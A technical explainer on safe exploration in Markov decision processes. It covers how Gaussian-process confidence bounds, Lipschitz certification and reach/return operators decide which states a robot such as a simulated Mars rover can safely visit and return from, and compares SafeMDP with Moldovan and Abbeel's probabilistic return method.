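# Computing safe and returnable states for exploration: finite and continuous state spaces

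## What makes a state safe to explore

Safe exploration is a problem in machine learning and control engineering in which a robot, or some other controlled system, has to learn about partly known surroundings by moving through them and taking measurements. One bad move may end the whole experiment. The system has to avoid places it cannot leave, as well as places where it would be damaged. For example, a rover on the floor of a crater may be undamaged, but if it cannot climb any of the slopes around it, it will never measure anything outside the crater again.

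In June 2004 NASA had to decide whether to send its rover Opportunity into Endurance, a Martian crater it might not be able to leave. The crater was 130 metres across, with old rock layers exposed a few metres down the inner slope. In *Mars Rovers Continue Unique Exploration of Mars* (2004), a release from JPL, which managed the mission, NASA's Edward Weiler said there was "no guarantee of getting out again". The team had therefore also weighed the science it would lose outside if the rover spent the rest of its working life in the crater. Engineers had driven a test rover up a rock surface tilted to 25 degrees, but this did not test loose sand. Four days later, a second JPL release under the same title described the plan for entry, which was to roll in with all six wheels, back out to the rim, and check traction from the track marks. The rover did this and drove farther in the next day,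 according to JPL's *Entering Endurance* (2004). When it was time to leave, operators gave up a planned route to the east because the ground on one side was steeper than 30 degrees and they could not be sure of crossing the sand on the other, as JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* records. A system that explores without supervision has to calculate whether it can get back before every move into new ground.

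### States, moves and the constraint

A state describes everything about the system's situation that affects what happens next. For a slow rover, that may be just the patch of ground it stands on, while for a car it includes speed and heading. The state space is the set of all states. It can be finite, like the cells of a grid, or continuous, like real-valued positions and speeds. An action is something the system can do in a state, and a transition is the resulting change of state. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for the next state that depends only on the current state and action, and a reward.

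*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) treats the simplest version of the problem, in which the state space is finite and each action has only one possible result. The system knows that result in advance, but it does not know how safe each state is. The safety of state s is written here as q(s). The system must visit only states where q(s) is at least a threshold h, and it can learn q only through noisy measurements.

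Turchetta and colleagues' test case shows how a move can be safe in only one direction. A simulated rover moves up, down, left or right between one-metre cells of a real Martian terrain model. The safety value of a move is the height of the cell it leaves minus the height of the cell it enters, and it must be at least −tan 25° metres, about −0.47. (Safety here depends on the move and not only on the cell, so the paper treats each move as an extra state.) If the next cell is 0.6 metres lower, driving down scores +0.6 and is allowed, but driving back scores −0.6 and is not, even though the map of possible moves has an arrow in both directions.

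To be safe to explore, a new state must satisfy the constraint, be reachable, and be returnable. Reachable means that the system can get there from states it already knows to be safe without passing through an unsafe one. Returnable means that it can then get back to those known states, again without passing through an unsafe one. A flat cell on the far side of a ravine satisfies the constraint, but the rover cannot reach it. The rover can reach the crater floor, which also satisfies the constraint, but it cannot get back.

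Turchetta and colleagues tested explorers that lacked one of these requirements, in a 120 by 70 metre area with a crater in one corner that the rover could enter but not leave. An explorer that respected the slope limit but didn't check that it could return soon reached a state with no safe path to its next measurement, and it explored very little. Another checked that it could return but ignored the slope limit. It relied on a map that showed the ground as flat, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. The test illustrates both failures, but it covered only one area and so doesn't show how common they are.

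*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same requirements for robots that skid or slip, and calls them immediate safety, safe return and safe arrival. Safe arrival is more demanding when motion is random, because every cell where the robot might end up has to be safe and returnable, not just the one it aimed for.

### Ergodicity

Much of the older theory of exploration needed no return requirement because it assumed that the environment was ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP as ergodic if the system can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, which is a rule that picks the action in each state. The system can therefore eventually recover from any mistake, so an algorithm can simply favour the states it has visited least. Many algorithms with strong exploration guarantees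 do roughly that.

Physical systems mostly violate the ergodicity assumption. A crashed model helicopter cannot take off again by itself, and a skier who descends into a valley without a lift cannot get back up. Moldovan and Abbeel object that authors presented ergodicity as a harmless technicality, although most real systems would break before being explored to any reasonable extent. They therefore allow only policies that preserve the ability to return with a chosen probability. Turchetta and colleagues instead look for a part of the state space where the assumption holds and keep the system there.

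*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook definition of "ergodic" that is much stricter than Moldovan and Abbeel's. Under this definition, an MDP is ergodic only if every fixed deterministic policy leads to a single recurrent class, a group of states among which the system keeps circulating. A grid on which the rover can drive anywhere or stand still meets Moldovan and Abbeel's definition but not the textbook one, because the policy "always stand still" makes each cell a recurrent class of its own.

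Baumann and colleagues focus mainly on rewards, which are ergodic when one agent's long-run average equals the average over many agents. They describe a delivery robot with a fast route that carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction on each trip. The fast route earns about 89 points per trip against 80 for the safe one, but a robot that always takes the fast route has roughly a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips. Destruction is an absorbing state, which the system never leaves, and it breaks ergodicity in all of these senses. Below, ergodicity has Moldovan and Abbeel's meaning.

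### How to certify a state nobody has visited

Reachability and returnability depend on paths, so a system that knows its own dynamics can determine both once it knows which states are safe. The safety constraint is harder to check because the system must establish that q(s) ≥ h before it visits s, using measurements taken at other states.

This is impossible without an assumption that ties neighbouring states together. If q could jump arbitrarily from one cell to the next, a thousand good readings would give no information about the next cell. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) make a parallel argument for unknown dynamics in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. They prove that a safe zone already as large as the current model allows can grow only if the model becomes more precise somewhere outside it. Because all the data come from inside the zone,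 they conclude that a continuity assumption is necessary to carry information across the boundary. The argument seems to require only some rule linking inside to outside, but continuity is the usual one.

The common tool is a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(s, s′), a function that expresses how closely the values at two states should resemble each other. After n measurements yₙ with noise variance ρ², the predicted mean and variance at a state s are

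μ(s) = kₙ(s)ᵀ (Kₙ + ρ²I)⁻¹ yₙ

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₙ(s)ᵀ (Kₙ + ρ²I)⁻¹ kₙ(s)

Here kₙ(s) lists the kernel values between s and each measured state, Kₙ is the matrix of kernel values among the measured states, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance starts at k(s, s) and falls as the system measures similar states. It depends on where the system took the readings, but not on their values.

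From these come a lower and an upper confidence bound:

l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s)

u(s) = μ(s) + √β σ(s)

The factor β sets the width between the bounds. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses √β = B + 4ρ√(γₙ + 1 + log(1/p)). B is an assumed limit on how rough q is relative to the kernel, ρ is the noise level, and γₙ is the information capacity, the most that n noisy measurements can reveal about q. With this choice, the probability that the true q lies between the bounds at every state and after every measurement simultaneously is at least 1 − p. The system also keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has computed for each state, so certified states stay certified.

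That guarantee requires very cautious exploration. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their experiments, aiming for safety in each round separately rather than over the whole run.

The bounds give two sets. The pessimistic safe set contains the states with l(s) ≥ h, which are safe with high probability, and the system may move only among these. The optimistic safe set contains the states with u(s) ≥ h, which might be safe. States outside the optimistic set are almost certainly unsafe, so the system can ignore them. Exploration aims to find out which states in the optimistic set but outside the pessimistic set are safe.

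A second route to certification uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast q can change per unit of distance. If s′ is a known safe state at distance d(s, s′) from s, then q(s) cannot be lower than q(s′) by more than L d(s, s′). The system may therefore certify s whenever

l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h

If the threshold is h = 0 and a measured cell s′ has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.1, then √β = 2 gives the bounds l = 0.8 and u = 1.2. With L = 0.25 per metre, a cell three metres away has a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, which is above zero, so the rover may treat it as safe. A cell four metres away has a lower bound of 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 and stays uncertified, because the rover cannot yet tell whether it is safe.

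More readings at s′ might help. If the true value there were as high as the upper bound, the cell four metres away would get 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 and pass. That makes s′ an expander, a safe state where a measurement could allow further states to be certified. Even if the value at s′ were known exactly, it could be used to certify cells at most 4.8 metres away. To certify cells beyond that, the rover has to drive to a newly certified cell and measure there.

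The Lipschitz step and the direct check l(s) ≥ h are alternatives, but researchers mix them in practice. In their Mars experiments, Turchetta and colleagues used the GP bounds directly to decide which states were safe, and used L only to find expanders. Prajapat and colleagues start with the direct check, then add any other states that a known L can certify.

### Why exploration needs a safe seed

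The Lipschitz rule certifies a new state from one already known to be safe, so it needs at least one safe state to start. The GP does not supply one. Before any data, with a predicted mean of zero everywhere and a threshold of zero, the lower bound is −√β σ(s), which is negative at every state. The pessimistic set is therefore empty, and the system is not permitted to move or even to stay where it is. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) note in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that without an initial set of safe decisions, the first step may already fail.

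Exploration therefore starts from a safe seed, a small set of states that someone has declared safe from outside knowledge. The 2016 method gives these states an initial lower bound of exactly h. Under the Lipschitz rule, that bound can't certify any other state as safe. The system takes its first measurements in the seed and uses them to expand the safe set.

The seed has to satisfy the path requirements too. Turchetta and colleagues require a safe path within the seed from each of its states to every other. A single state with an action that leads back to itself is enough. For continuous systems, Prajapat and colleagues require that some controller can keep the system inside the seed, and that the system can be steered safely between any two points of the seed within a fixed time. A vehicle standing still at a safe spot meets both conditions. No calculation checks the seed itself, and if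 it contains an unsafe state, the later guarantees fail.

### Staying safe and getting back

For systems with momentum, satisfying a constraint now is not enough to make a state safe. Suppose a car is ten metres from a wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes need 25 metres to stop it. The car satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall", but it is going to hit the wall. Researchers have therefore strengthened the requirement in two ways that are easy to confuse.

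One requirement is that the system can stay safe forever. An invariant set is a set of states in which some controller can keep the system indefinitely. If all its states satisfy the constraint, a system that starts inside never has to violate it. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) defines safety as meeting the limits on state and control at all future steps with probability at least 1 − δ, and certifies it by constructing such a set. Yang and colleagues use a similar construction called a feasible zone, a collection of state-action pairs that satisfy the constraint and never lead out of the collection.

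The other requirement is to be able to get back to a particular set of states. A rover parked on the crater floor can stay there, so the floor is invariant. A method that guarantees only invariance therefore allows the rover onto the floor, but one that guarantees return to the rim keeps it out.

Return is the stronger guarantee when the destination is a safe invariant set, because the system can go back and stay there. Otherwise, a safe path back guarantees safety only until the system arrives. Prajapat and colleagues therefore require the return set to be invariant, as do Shinde and colleagues in the finite version of their method. In the continuous version, Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement and keep only safety at each instant, which they acknowledge gives up the guarantee of finishing the task.

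The guarantee a system needs depends on what happens after it reaches a dead end. Yang and colleagues assume that the experimenter can start the system in any state but cannot interrupt it once it is running. Someone can then place it elsewhere for the next trial, so being unable to drive back does little harm. Nobody can do that for a rover on Mars, but even there the ability to return can be worth risking. NASA sent Opportunity into Endurance crater knowing that it might not get out, because the rocks seemed worth the risk. Requiring return protects all later exploration but rules out any discovery that the system can reach only by a route it cannot reverse.

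### Does anyone need the whole set?

A state is returnable if a safe path back exists, so finding one such path is enough to prove this for any one state. The 2016 method of Turchetta and colleagues instead recomputes the complete set of safe, reachable and returnable states after every measurement. The system can then compare all candidates for the next measurement and tell when nothing is left to explore.

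Finding the states that are safe to explore takes both measurement and computation, and a method can reduce either. Turchetta and colleagues argued in 2019 that measuring enough to learn the safety of every state is often unnecessary. A rover heading for one outcrop, for example, doesn't need to know exactly where the safe ground behind it ends. Prajapat and colleagues reduce computation. They define the set of states that the system can reach and return from, but instead of listing those states, they search for a single trajectory that goes to an informative point and comes back. Checking only the state the system is about to enter, rather than storing the whole set, makes little difference on a small grid but a large one when the grid is fine or the state has many variables.

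## Computing the returnable set on a finite state space

SafeMDP, a 2016 algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, computes all the states that the system can safely visit and come back from. It assumes that the transition function f(s, a), which gives the state that action a leads to from state s, is known and that only the safety value q(s) is unknown. For the rover, "go north" always leads to the next cell north on the map, and any uncertainty about the ground in between counts as uncertainty about q.

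Separating safety from return makes the return problem much easier. The GP determines which states the system may treat as safe. The states and moves then form a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each move, and an algorithm can find the states with a way back by following the arrows. Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier method handled safety and return together. It had to solve a large linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) at every time step, which Turchetta and colleagues considered demanding even for small state spaces.

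SafeMDP keeps two sets. S is the pessimistic safe set. V, the visitable set, contains the members of S that the system can also reach and return from. V starts as the safe seed, and each round then has six steps:

1. Recompute S from the GP's current bounds.
2. Recompute V from S and the previous round's V.
3. Find the expanders in V.
4. Choose the expander with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds.
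5. Drive to it along the shortest path inside S.
6. Take a measurement there and update the GP.

A round contains one measurement but often many moves, because the chosen state may be on the far side of the safe area.

### The reach and return operators

Step 2 uses two operators, rules that take a set of states and add more states to it. The reach operator adds every state that the system can enter from V in one move:

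Reach(V) = V ∪ {s : f(s′, a) = s for some s′ in V and some action a}

The return operator works in the other direction. It adds every state in S that has an action leading into V:

Return(S, V) = V ∪ {s in S : f(s, a) is in V for some action a}

One application finds only the states that are a single move from V. A way back may take many moves, so SafeMDP applies the operator again to its own result:

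Returnₙ(S, V) = Return(S, Returnₙ₋₁(S, V))

It repeats this until nothing changes. The result, written here as Return\*(S, V), contains every state from which some path through S leads to V, however long the path is. The new visitable set in round t consists of the states that pass all three tests:

Vₜ = Sₜ ∩ Reach(Vₜ₋₁) ∩ Return\*(Sₜ, Vₜ₋₁)

Under the formula, a new state must be exactly one move away from the old visitable set, but the path back from it can have any length.

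### An example with five states

Suppose there are five states, A to E, which all satisfy the constraint, and the GP has already certified all of them. The seed is A. The system can move only from A to B, from B to A or C, from C to D or E, and from D to B. The only action in E leads back to E.

Starting from {A}, the return operator gives:

| Application | New move found into the set | Set afterwards |
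|---|---|---|
| 1 | B to A | {A, B} |
| 2 | D to B | {A, B, D} |
| 3 | C to D | {A, B, C, D} |
| 4 | none | {A, B, C, D} |

The operator works backwards from A, so D, which can reach A in two moves, enters the set before C, which needs three. This happens even though the system has to pass through C to get to D. E never enters because its only move leads to itself, so it could join the set only if it were already a member.

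Now suppose the GP has not certified D. The operator starts from {A}, adds B and stops. C has moves only to D, which is no longer in S, and to E, which has no way out. C is therefore no longer returnable, even though its safety value and bounds are the same and B still has a move to it. Whether a state is returnable depends on which other states the system has certified, so SafeMDP has to recompute the set whenever S grows. If a later measurement at A or B certifies D, C becomes returnable without any new information about C.

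A conference reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why a system that is always in a safe state needs to be able to return. One reason is that in state E, as on the crater floor, the system would stay safe but never measure anything else. Another is that if the GP has certified neither D nor E, a system that drove into C would have no certified move left. C has no action that lets the system stay, so it would have to take a move that might be unsafe.

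### Why the visitable set grows one move at a time

With all five states certified again, the return operator gives {A, B, C, D} in the first round. The reach operator takes three rounds to reach all four. From the seed {A}, it first adds only B, so V₁ = {A, B}. In the second round it adds C, so V₂ = {A, B, C}. In the third it reaches both D and E, but only D is returnable, so V₃ = {A, B, C, D}. V stays the same after that.

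The system needs to be able to plan its paths through all of S, not just V. In the second round, C is visitable and D is not, but the only way back from C leads through D, which is in S. If the system had to stay inside V, it could drive into C and then have no permitted way out. The paper's pseudocode and proof restrict the shortest path to S, but one sentence in the paper restricts it to V.

Since every round includes a measurement, the one-move limit can waste measurements. A state ten moves from the seed cannot become visitable before round ten, even if the GP certified everything on the way in round one. In their 2019 method, Turchetta and colleagues instead use a single round to alternate between expanding the pessimistic set and cutting it back to the reachable and returnable states until nothing changes. In the five-state example, this would admit B, C and D immediately. They expect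 both methods to end with the same set in the worst case, but the newer one to explore more efficiently.

### Slopes that the rover can only descend

On the Martian grid, each move has its own state. Choosing an action in a cell leads to the state for that move, and the only action there leads to the next cell. With this setup, the operators work without modification.

For the rover at the top of the 0.6-metre drop, the state for driving down can enter S, but the state for driving back up cannot. The return operator therefore cannot pass through the climb as it works backwards from the upper cell. If no other certified route leads up, the lower cell is not returnable. The state for driving down is not returnable either, because it leads only to the lower cell. The rover therefore stays at the top, even though the drop satisfies the constraint.

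### How many repetitions it takes

Each application of the return operator either adds at least one state or changes nothing. Once an application changes nothing, every later one would receive the same input and also change nothing, so the computation can stop. A set that starts with at least one of N states can grow at most N − 1 times, so the computation reaches its fixed point, the set that the operator no longer changes, within N applications.

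Turchetta and colleagues prove this by showing that a state belongs to Returnₙ(S, V) exactly when some path of at most n moves leads from it to V, with every state before the last one in S. The shortest such path never visits a state twice, because cutting out the loop would shorten it, so it cannot have more moves than there are states. The slowest case is a one-way corridor with the seed at its far end, where each application adds only one state.

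A program that followed the definition literally would check every move again in every application. In the five-state example that is seven moves in each of four applications, or 28 checks. A backward graph search finds the same set with much less work:

1. Mark the states in V as found and put them in a queue.
2. Take a state out of the queue and look at each move that leads into it.
3. If the move comes from a state that is in S and not yet found, mark that state as found and add it to the queue.
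4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

Each state joins the queue at most once, so the search checks each move at most once. Starting from A, it finds the move from B. At B it finds the moves from A, which is already marked, and from D, which is new. At D it finds the move from C, and at C it finds the move from B, which is already marked. The queue is empty after these five checks. The search never checks the moves into E, because E never joins the queue.

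This search requires a list of the moves into each state, which is the graph with all its arrows reversed. SafeMDP's *API Documentation* describes a function for the returnable set that takes both the graph and a reversed graph as inputs, which is consistent with a backward search. A 120 by 70 grid has 8,400 cells and about 33,000 moves between neighbours, which a computer can search easily, but these numbers rise quickly with finer grids and more state variables.

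### Choosing where to measure next

SafeMDP measures only at expanders. To find them, it counts, for each state s in V, the uncertified states that a reading as high as the upper bound would certify:

g(s) = the number of states s′ outside S with u(s) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h

Any state with g(s) > 0 is an expander. The system chooses the expander with the largest width w(s) = u(s) − l(s), because we can learn the most from a single noisy reading where the uncertainty is greatest.

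Consider three visitable cells, with a threshold of zero and L = 0.25 per metre:

| Cell | Bounds | Width | Nearest uncertified cell | Upper bound minus L × distance | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 | 8 m | −0.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.8 | 4 m | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 | 3 m | 0.15 | yes |

Cell 1 is the most uncertain, but even the best possible reading there would not certify anything new, so the system goes to cell 2.

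The rule only checks whether the count g(s) is above zero, so a cell that could certify fifty others has no priority over a cell that could certify one. The count also includes states that the system could never visit, such as flat ground across a ravine. The rule doesn't account for distance either, which Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge can lead to long drives between measurements. A reviewer worried that the robot might go back and forth between two distant ends of the area.

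After choosing a target, the system uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest path to it through states in S. A path always exists because the system can go through the seed, although the shortest path is often more direct. From any state in V, the system can return through S to the previous round's V, then to the V of the round before, and so on back to the seed. The seed is connected by assumption, and the reach operator guarantees a path from it to the target, built up one move per round.

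SafeMDP stops when no expanders remain, or when the widest gap among them is at most ε, a tolerance the user chooses.

### What the theorem guarantees

No algorithm can explore everything that is really safe, because noisy measurements never reveal q exactly. Turchetta and colleagues therefore first define the most that an algorithm could hope to achieve. Suppose it knew q to within ε at every state in V. With the Lipschitz rule, it could then certify

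Safe_ε(V) = V ∪ {s : q(s′) − ε − L d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in V}

Some of these states may be unreachable or have no way back, so the definition also applies the reach and return requirements, with Safe_ε(V) in place of S. With the enlarged V, the algorithm can certify more states, and the process repeats until nothing changes. M_ε denotes the final set when the process starts from the seed. M₀ is the same set when q is known exactly wherever the algorithm can go, so M_ε is never larger than M₀.

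The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, every state the system passes through satisfies the constraint and, after a finite number of measurements, V contains all of M_ε and nothing outside M₀. Here M_ε is the set of states the system could certify with an error of ε, and M₀ is the set it could certify with perfect measurements. The theorem also bounds the number of measurements in terms of the size of M₀, the tolerance and the information capacity.

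The safety part of the proof depends on the confidence bounds. Suppose they hold at every state in every round, which they do with probability at least 1 − p if β is large enough. When SafeMDP certifies a state s from a visitable state s′, then

q(s) ≥ q(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h

The first inequality is the Lipschitz assumption, the second holds because l(s′) is a true lower bound, and the third is the certification rule. Every state in S is therefore safe, and the system moves only through S. The same inequalities show that V cannot grow beyond M₀.

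To prove completeness, suppose that V has stopped growing but still lacks part of M_ε. Then some missing state s is one expansion away, so V contains a state s′ with q(s′) − ε − L d(s, s′) ≥ h. As long as s is uncertified, s′ counts as an expander, because its upper bound is at least q(s′). While V stays the same, no new expanders can appear, and the system keeps measuring the expander with the widest gap between its upper and lower bounds. These measurements can provide only a limited amount of information about q, so after enough of them every remaining expander has a gap of at most ε. The lower bound at s′ is then at least q(s′) − ε, which certifies s.

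To join V, s must also have a certified return path. The same argument applies to every state on that path, so the system certifies those states too. V therefore grows, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped. Because M₀ is finite, V can grow only finitely many times, so it eventually contains all of M_ε.

"Complete" here means complete as far as the Lipschitz rule allows, which can leave out much of the safe area. Suppose a long corridor between unsafe walls is divided into one-metre cells, each with q = 0.2. With a threshold of zero and L = 0.25 per metre, even a perfect measurement of one cell gives its neighbour a lower bound of only 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The system can therefore never drive far into the corridor, although every cell is safe and the way back is open. With half-metre cells, the bound would be 0.2 − 0.125 = 0.075, and the system could proceed. A finer grid can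 thus make more of the safe area explorable, but it also makes the graph larger.

### The Mars simulation

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in the same 120 by 70 metre area as the explorers that lacked a requirement, using a terrain model made from orbital images. The rover started on fairly level ground in the middle of the top edge. There was a hill it could not climb in the top right corner, and the crater was in the bottom right. The area was divided into 8,400 cells. Moldovan and Abbeel had used 20-metre cells for the same kind of task, which would have produced only about 21 cells here.

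The simulated rover could climb 30 degrees, but the experiment used a threshold of 25 degrees to leave a margin. The GP modelled the height of the ground, with a prior standard deviation of 10 metres, a length scale of 14.5 metres (roughly the distance over which heights are similar) and measurement noise of 7.5 centimetres. The safety of a move is measured by the difference between two heights, so the GP also gives bounds for moves. Neighbouring cells have similar heights, so the uncertainty about a step between them is much smaller than 10 metres. With these settings and the paper's kernel, it works out to about 0.89 metres before any measurements. That is still far too much to certify a move, so the rover depends on its seed.

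Each explorer ran for 525 iterations or until it first attempted an unsafe action:

| Explorer | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| Without expanders, measuring the most uncertain safe move | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without the return requirement | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
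| Without the slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and later attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The explorer without expanders followed the same safety and return rules as SafeMDP, so it is the most informative comparison for how measurements were chosen. It took its 525 measurements wherever uncertainty was greatest, including places where the result could not expand the safe set. SafeMDP left some safe moves near the crater unexplored because there was too little data there to certify them as safe with the GP.

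The theorem does not cover this run, because the experiment fixed β at 2. Under the paper's formula, this places the bounds √2, or about 1.4, standard deviations from the mean. If a move's lower bound lies exactly on the threshold, the move has about an 8 per cent chance of being below the threshold under the GP model. Such a move would not necessarily damage the rover, given the five-degree margin, but the risk adds up over hundreds of moves.

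The theorem asks for far more caution:

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/p)

Here t is the number of the measurement and B limits how rough q can be. For the hundredth measurement and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the second term alone makes the bounds extend about 360 standard deviations on each side, even if γₜ were only 1. To certify a move across ground that looked perfectly level, the rover would need an estimate of the height difference with a standard deviation of at most about 1.3 millimetres, when a single reading has an error of 75 millimetres. With β = 2, a standard deviation of 33 centimetres is enough. The simulation therefore shows that a much less cautious version of SafeMDP can explore this terrain well, but gives little indication of how far the rover would have got with the theorem's own bounds.

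Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the GP settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, which they attribute to the one-metre grid. They suggest that more cautious settings would work on a finer grid. One of the paper's reviewers asked how anyone could choose the settings when the terrain is unknown, and how sensitive safety was to a poor choice. The experiment used one set of values, so it does not answer the second question. This sensitivity is a serious concern for a real rover, because a length scale that is too long makes the GP overconfident about ground it has not measured, and the return search then counts unsafe cells as part of a safe route back.

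Two reviewers also noted that the paper did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method. SafeMDP plausibly needs less computation, since a graph search is much simpler than a large linear program, but the paper gives no running times for either method.

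## Return when transitions are random, unknown or changing

SafeMDP can list the returnable states because each move on its grid has a single result, the system knows that result in advance, and a safe cell stays safe. Real systems can violate each of these assumptions. A rover on loose sand may slide into a cell it did not choose. A robot in unfamiliar surroundings may not know what its actions will do. A sunlit cell near the Moon's south pole may go dark before a solar-powered rover gets back to it. Moldovan and Abbeel studied random and unknown transitions four years before SafeMDP and concluded that safety is a property of policies rather than states.

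### The chance of getting home

In their formulation, the system does not know the transition probabilities. It has a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs, and it updates this belief after every observation. The system leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy. At a random time T someone recalls it, perhaps because a helicopter is running low on fuel, and it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is one return policy for which

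E[Pr(the return policy reaches s₀ from s_T)] ≥ δ

E averages over both the MDPs in the belief and the states s_T the system might be in when it is recalled. The user chooses the safety level δ. A recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step. The Mars experiment uses γ = 0.999, so the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Forbidding a fixed set of unsafe states and actions, as SafeMDP does, is the most obvious simplification, but it cannot account for risk that depends on how often the rover repeats an action. Suppose a strip of soft sand lies between home and an outcrop, and each crossing has a 10 per cent chance of trapping the rover for good. A rover that crosses once and waits at the outcrop will get home with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is enough for δ = 0.8. If it makes two round trips, the probability falls to 0.9⁴, or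 about 0.66, and if it keeps crossing it will eventually get stuck. The rover visits the same states and takes the same actions there however many trips it makes, so a list of safe states and actions cannot permit one round trip without permitting any number of them.

A second simplification requires only that a way back exists in each possible MDP. Suppose two paths leave a ledge, one leading home and the other ending in a pit, and the rover considers each equally likely to be the one that leads home. A way back exists in both possible MDPs, but any return policy the rover commits to will fail in one of them, so its chance of getting home is 0.5. This is why the definition of δ-safe requires a single return policy for the whole belief.

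Planning with average transition probabilities can overestimate the rover's chance of getting home. Suppose the only way home leads up a rock step that has a 50 per cent chance of being low enough to climb. If the step is too high, every attempt will fail and leave the rover where it was, so the rover has a 50 per cent chance of being stranded. A planner that uses the average treats each attempt as having an independent 50 per cent chance of success, so it calculates that the rover will eventually get up if it keeps trying.

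### Why the exact condition is hard to check

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time. Their proof starts from 3SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "X or Y or not Z", is satisfied.

The reduction turns a 3SAT formula into an MDP in which the way home passes through each clause in turn. Each clause has three states, one per term, and the system can leave a state for the next clause only if its term is true. The belief makes every assignment of true and false equally likely. The chance of getting home is then above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so anyone who could always answer the first question could also solve 3SAT.

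The difficulty comes from correlation, because one variable can open or close moves in many places, and n variables give 2ⁿ possible maps. But the system, like SafeMDP, needs correlations to judge moves it has not tried.

### A stricter condition that can be computed

Instead of the exact condition, their algorithm enforces a lower bound on the chance of return. It plans with the average probabilities p but adds a penalty for each move whose result is uncertain:

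σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the true, unknown probability. The penalty is zero if the probabilities are known and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that a calculation using the average probabilities and the penalties never overestimates the true chance of return under the belief.

At the rock step, the penalty is −0.5 per attempt. Under the average model, the rover needs an expected two attempts to succeed, so the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, while the true chance is 0.5. The bound is safe but pessimistic, and for obstacles of this type it always implies twice the true probability of failure. In one of the paper's test grids, an unseen square blocked the way back at one of its five possible heights. The true chance of return was 0.8, but the same arithmetic would give a bound of about 0.6.

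The algorithm then solves two problems:

1. Find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of reaching home from each state s. Call this chance v(s).
2. Find the outbound policy that collects the most exploration reward, on the condition that the average of v at the time of recall, including the penalties on the way out, is at least δ.

The return policy affects the second problem only through v, so the algorithm can solve the two problems separately, each as a linear program. The system then takes one action, updates its belief and plans again.

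In the paper's pseudocode, the current state becomes home for each new plan, so the level δ applies to getting back to where the latest plan started. Over many steps the system could use up its allowed risk repeatedly, and the paper gives no bound on risk for the whole run.

### What the 2012 experiments found

The first experiments used random grids of between 10 × 10 and 40 × 40 squares, with heights from 1 to 5. The simulated robot could go down any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of neighbouring squares. Robots with the safety constraint uncovered more of the grid than those without it, which tended to drop into a hole early and get stuck.

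In the Mars experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel divided an area of 2 by 1 kilometres into a 50 × 100 grid and allowed descents of up to 45 degrees and climbs of up to 5 degrees. They measured exploration by how much entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the height map, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Explorer | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 s |
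| Safe, δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 s |
| Safe, δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 s |
| Average transitions without penalties, 0.98 | As poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 s |

The explorer without a constraint quickly got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of the three safe explorers learned more than twice as much as it did. Complete safety (δ = 1) was not possible on this terrain. The explorer that planned with plain averages also did badly, which suggests that the rock-step problem occurs in practice. The sizes of these differences are uncertain because the results come from one area and the paper reports no spread for them.

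Planning at δ = 0.98 took three to four times as long as planning without the constraint, and 15,000 steps at that rate would take about a day. This is fast enough for a slow rover, which needs many minutes to cross a 20-metre cell, but the grid had only 5,000 cells.

### Transitions that are fixed but unknown

Later researchers went back to using sets of states, which take less computation, but they addressed only part of the 2012 problem. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) assumes that each action has a single result, which the robot does not know until it tries the action. The paper defines a state as safe if the robot can certainly get back from it to the seed, and uses no separate safety function.

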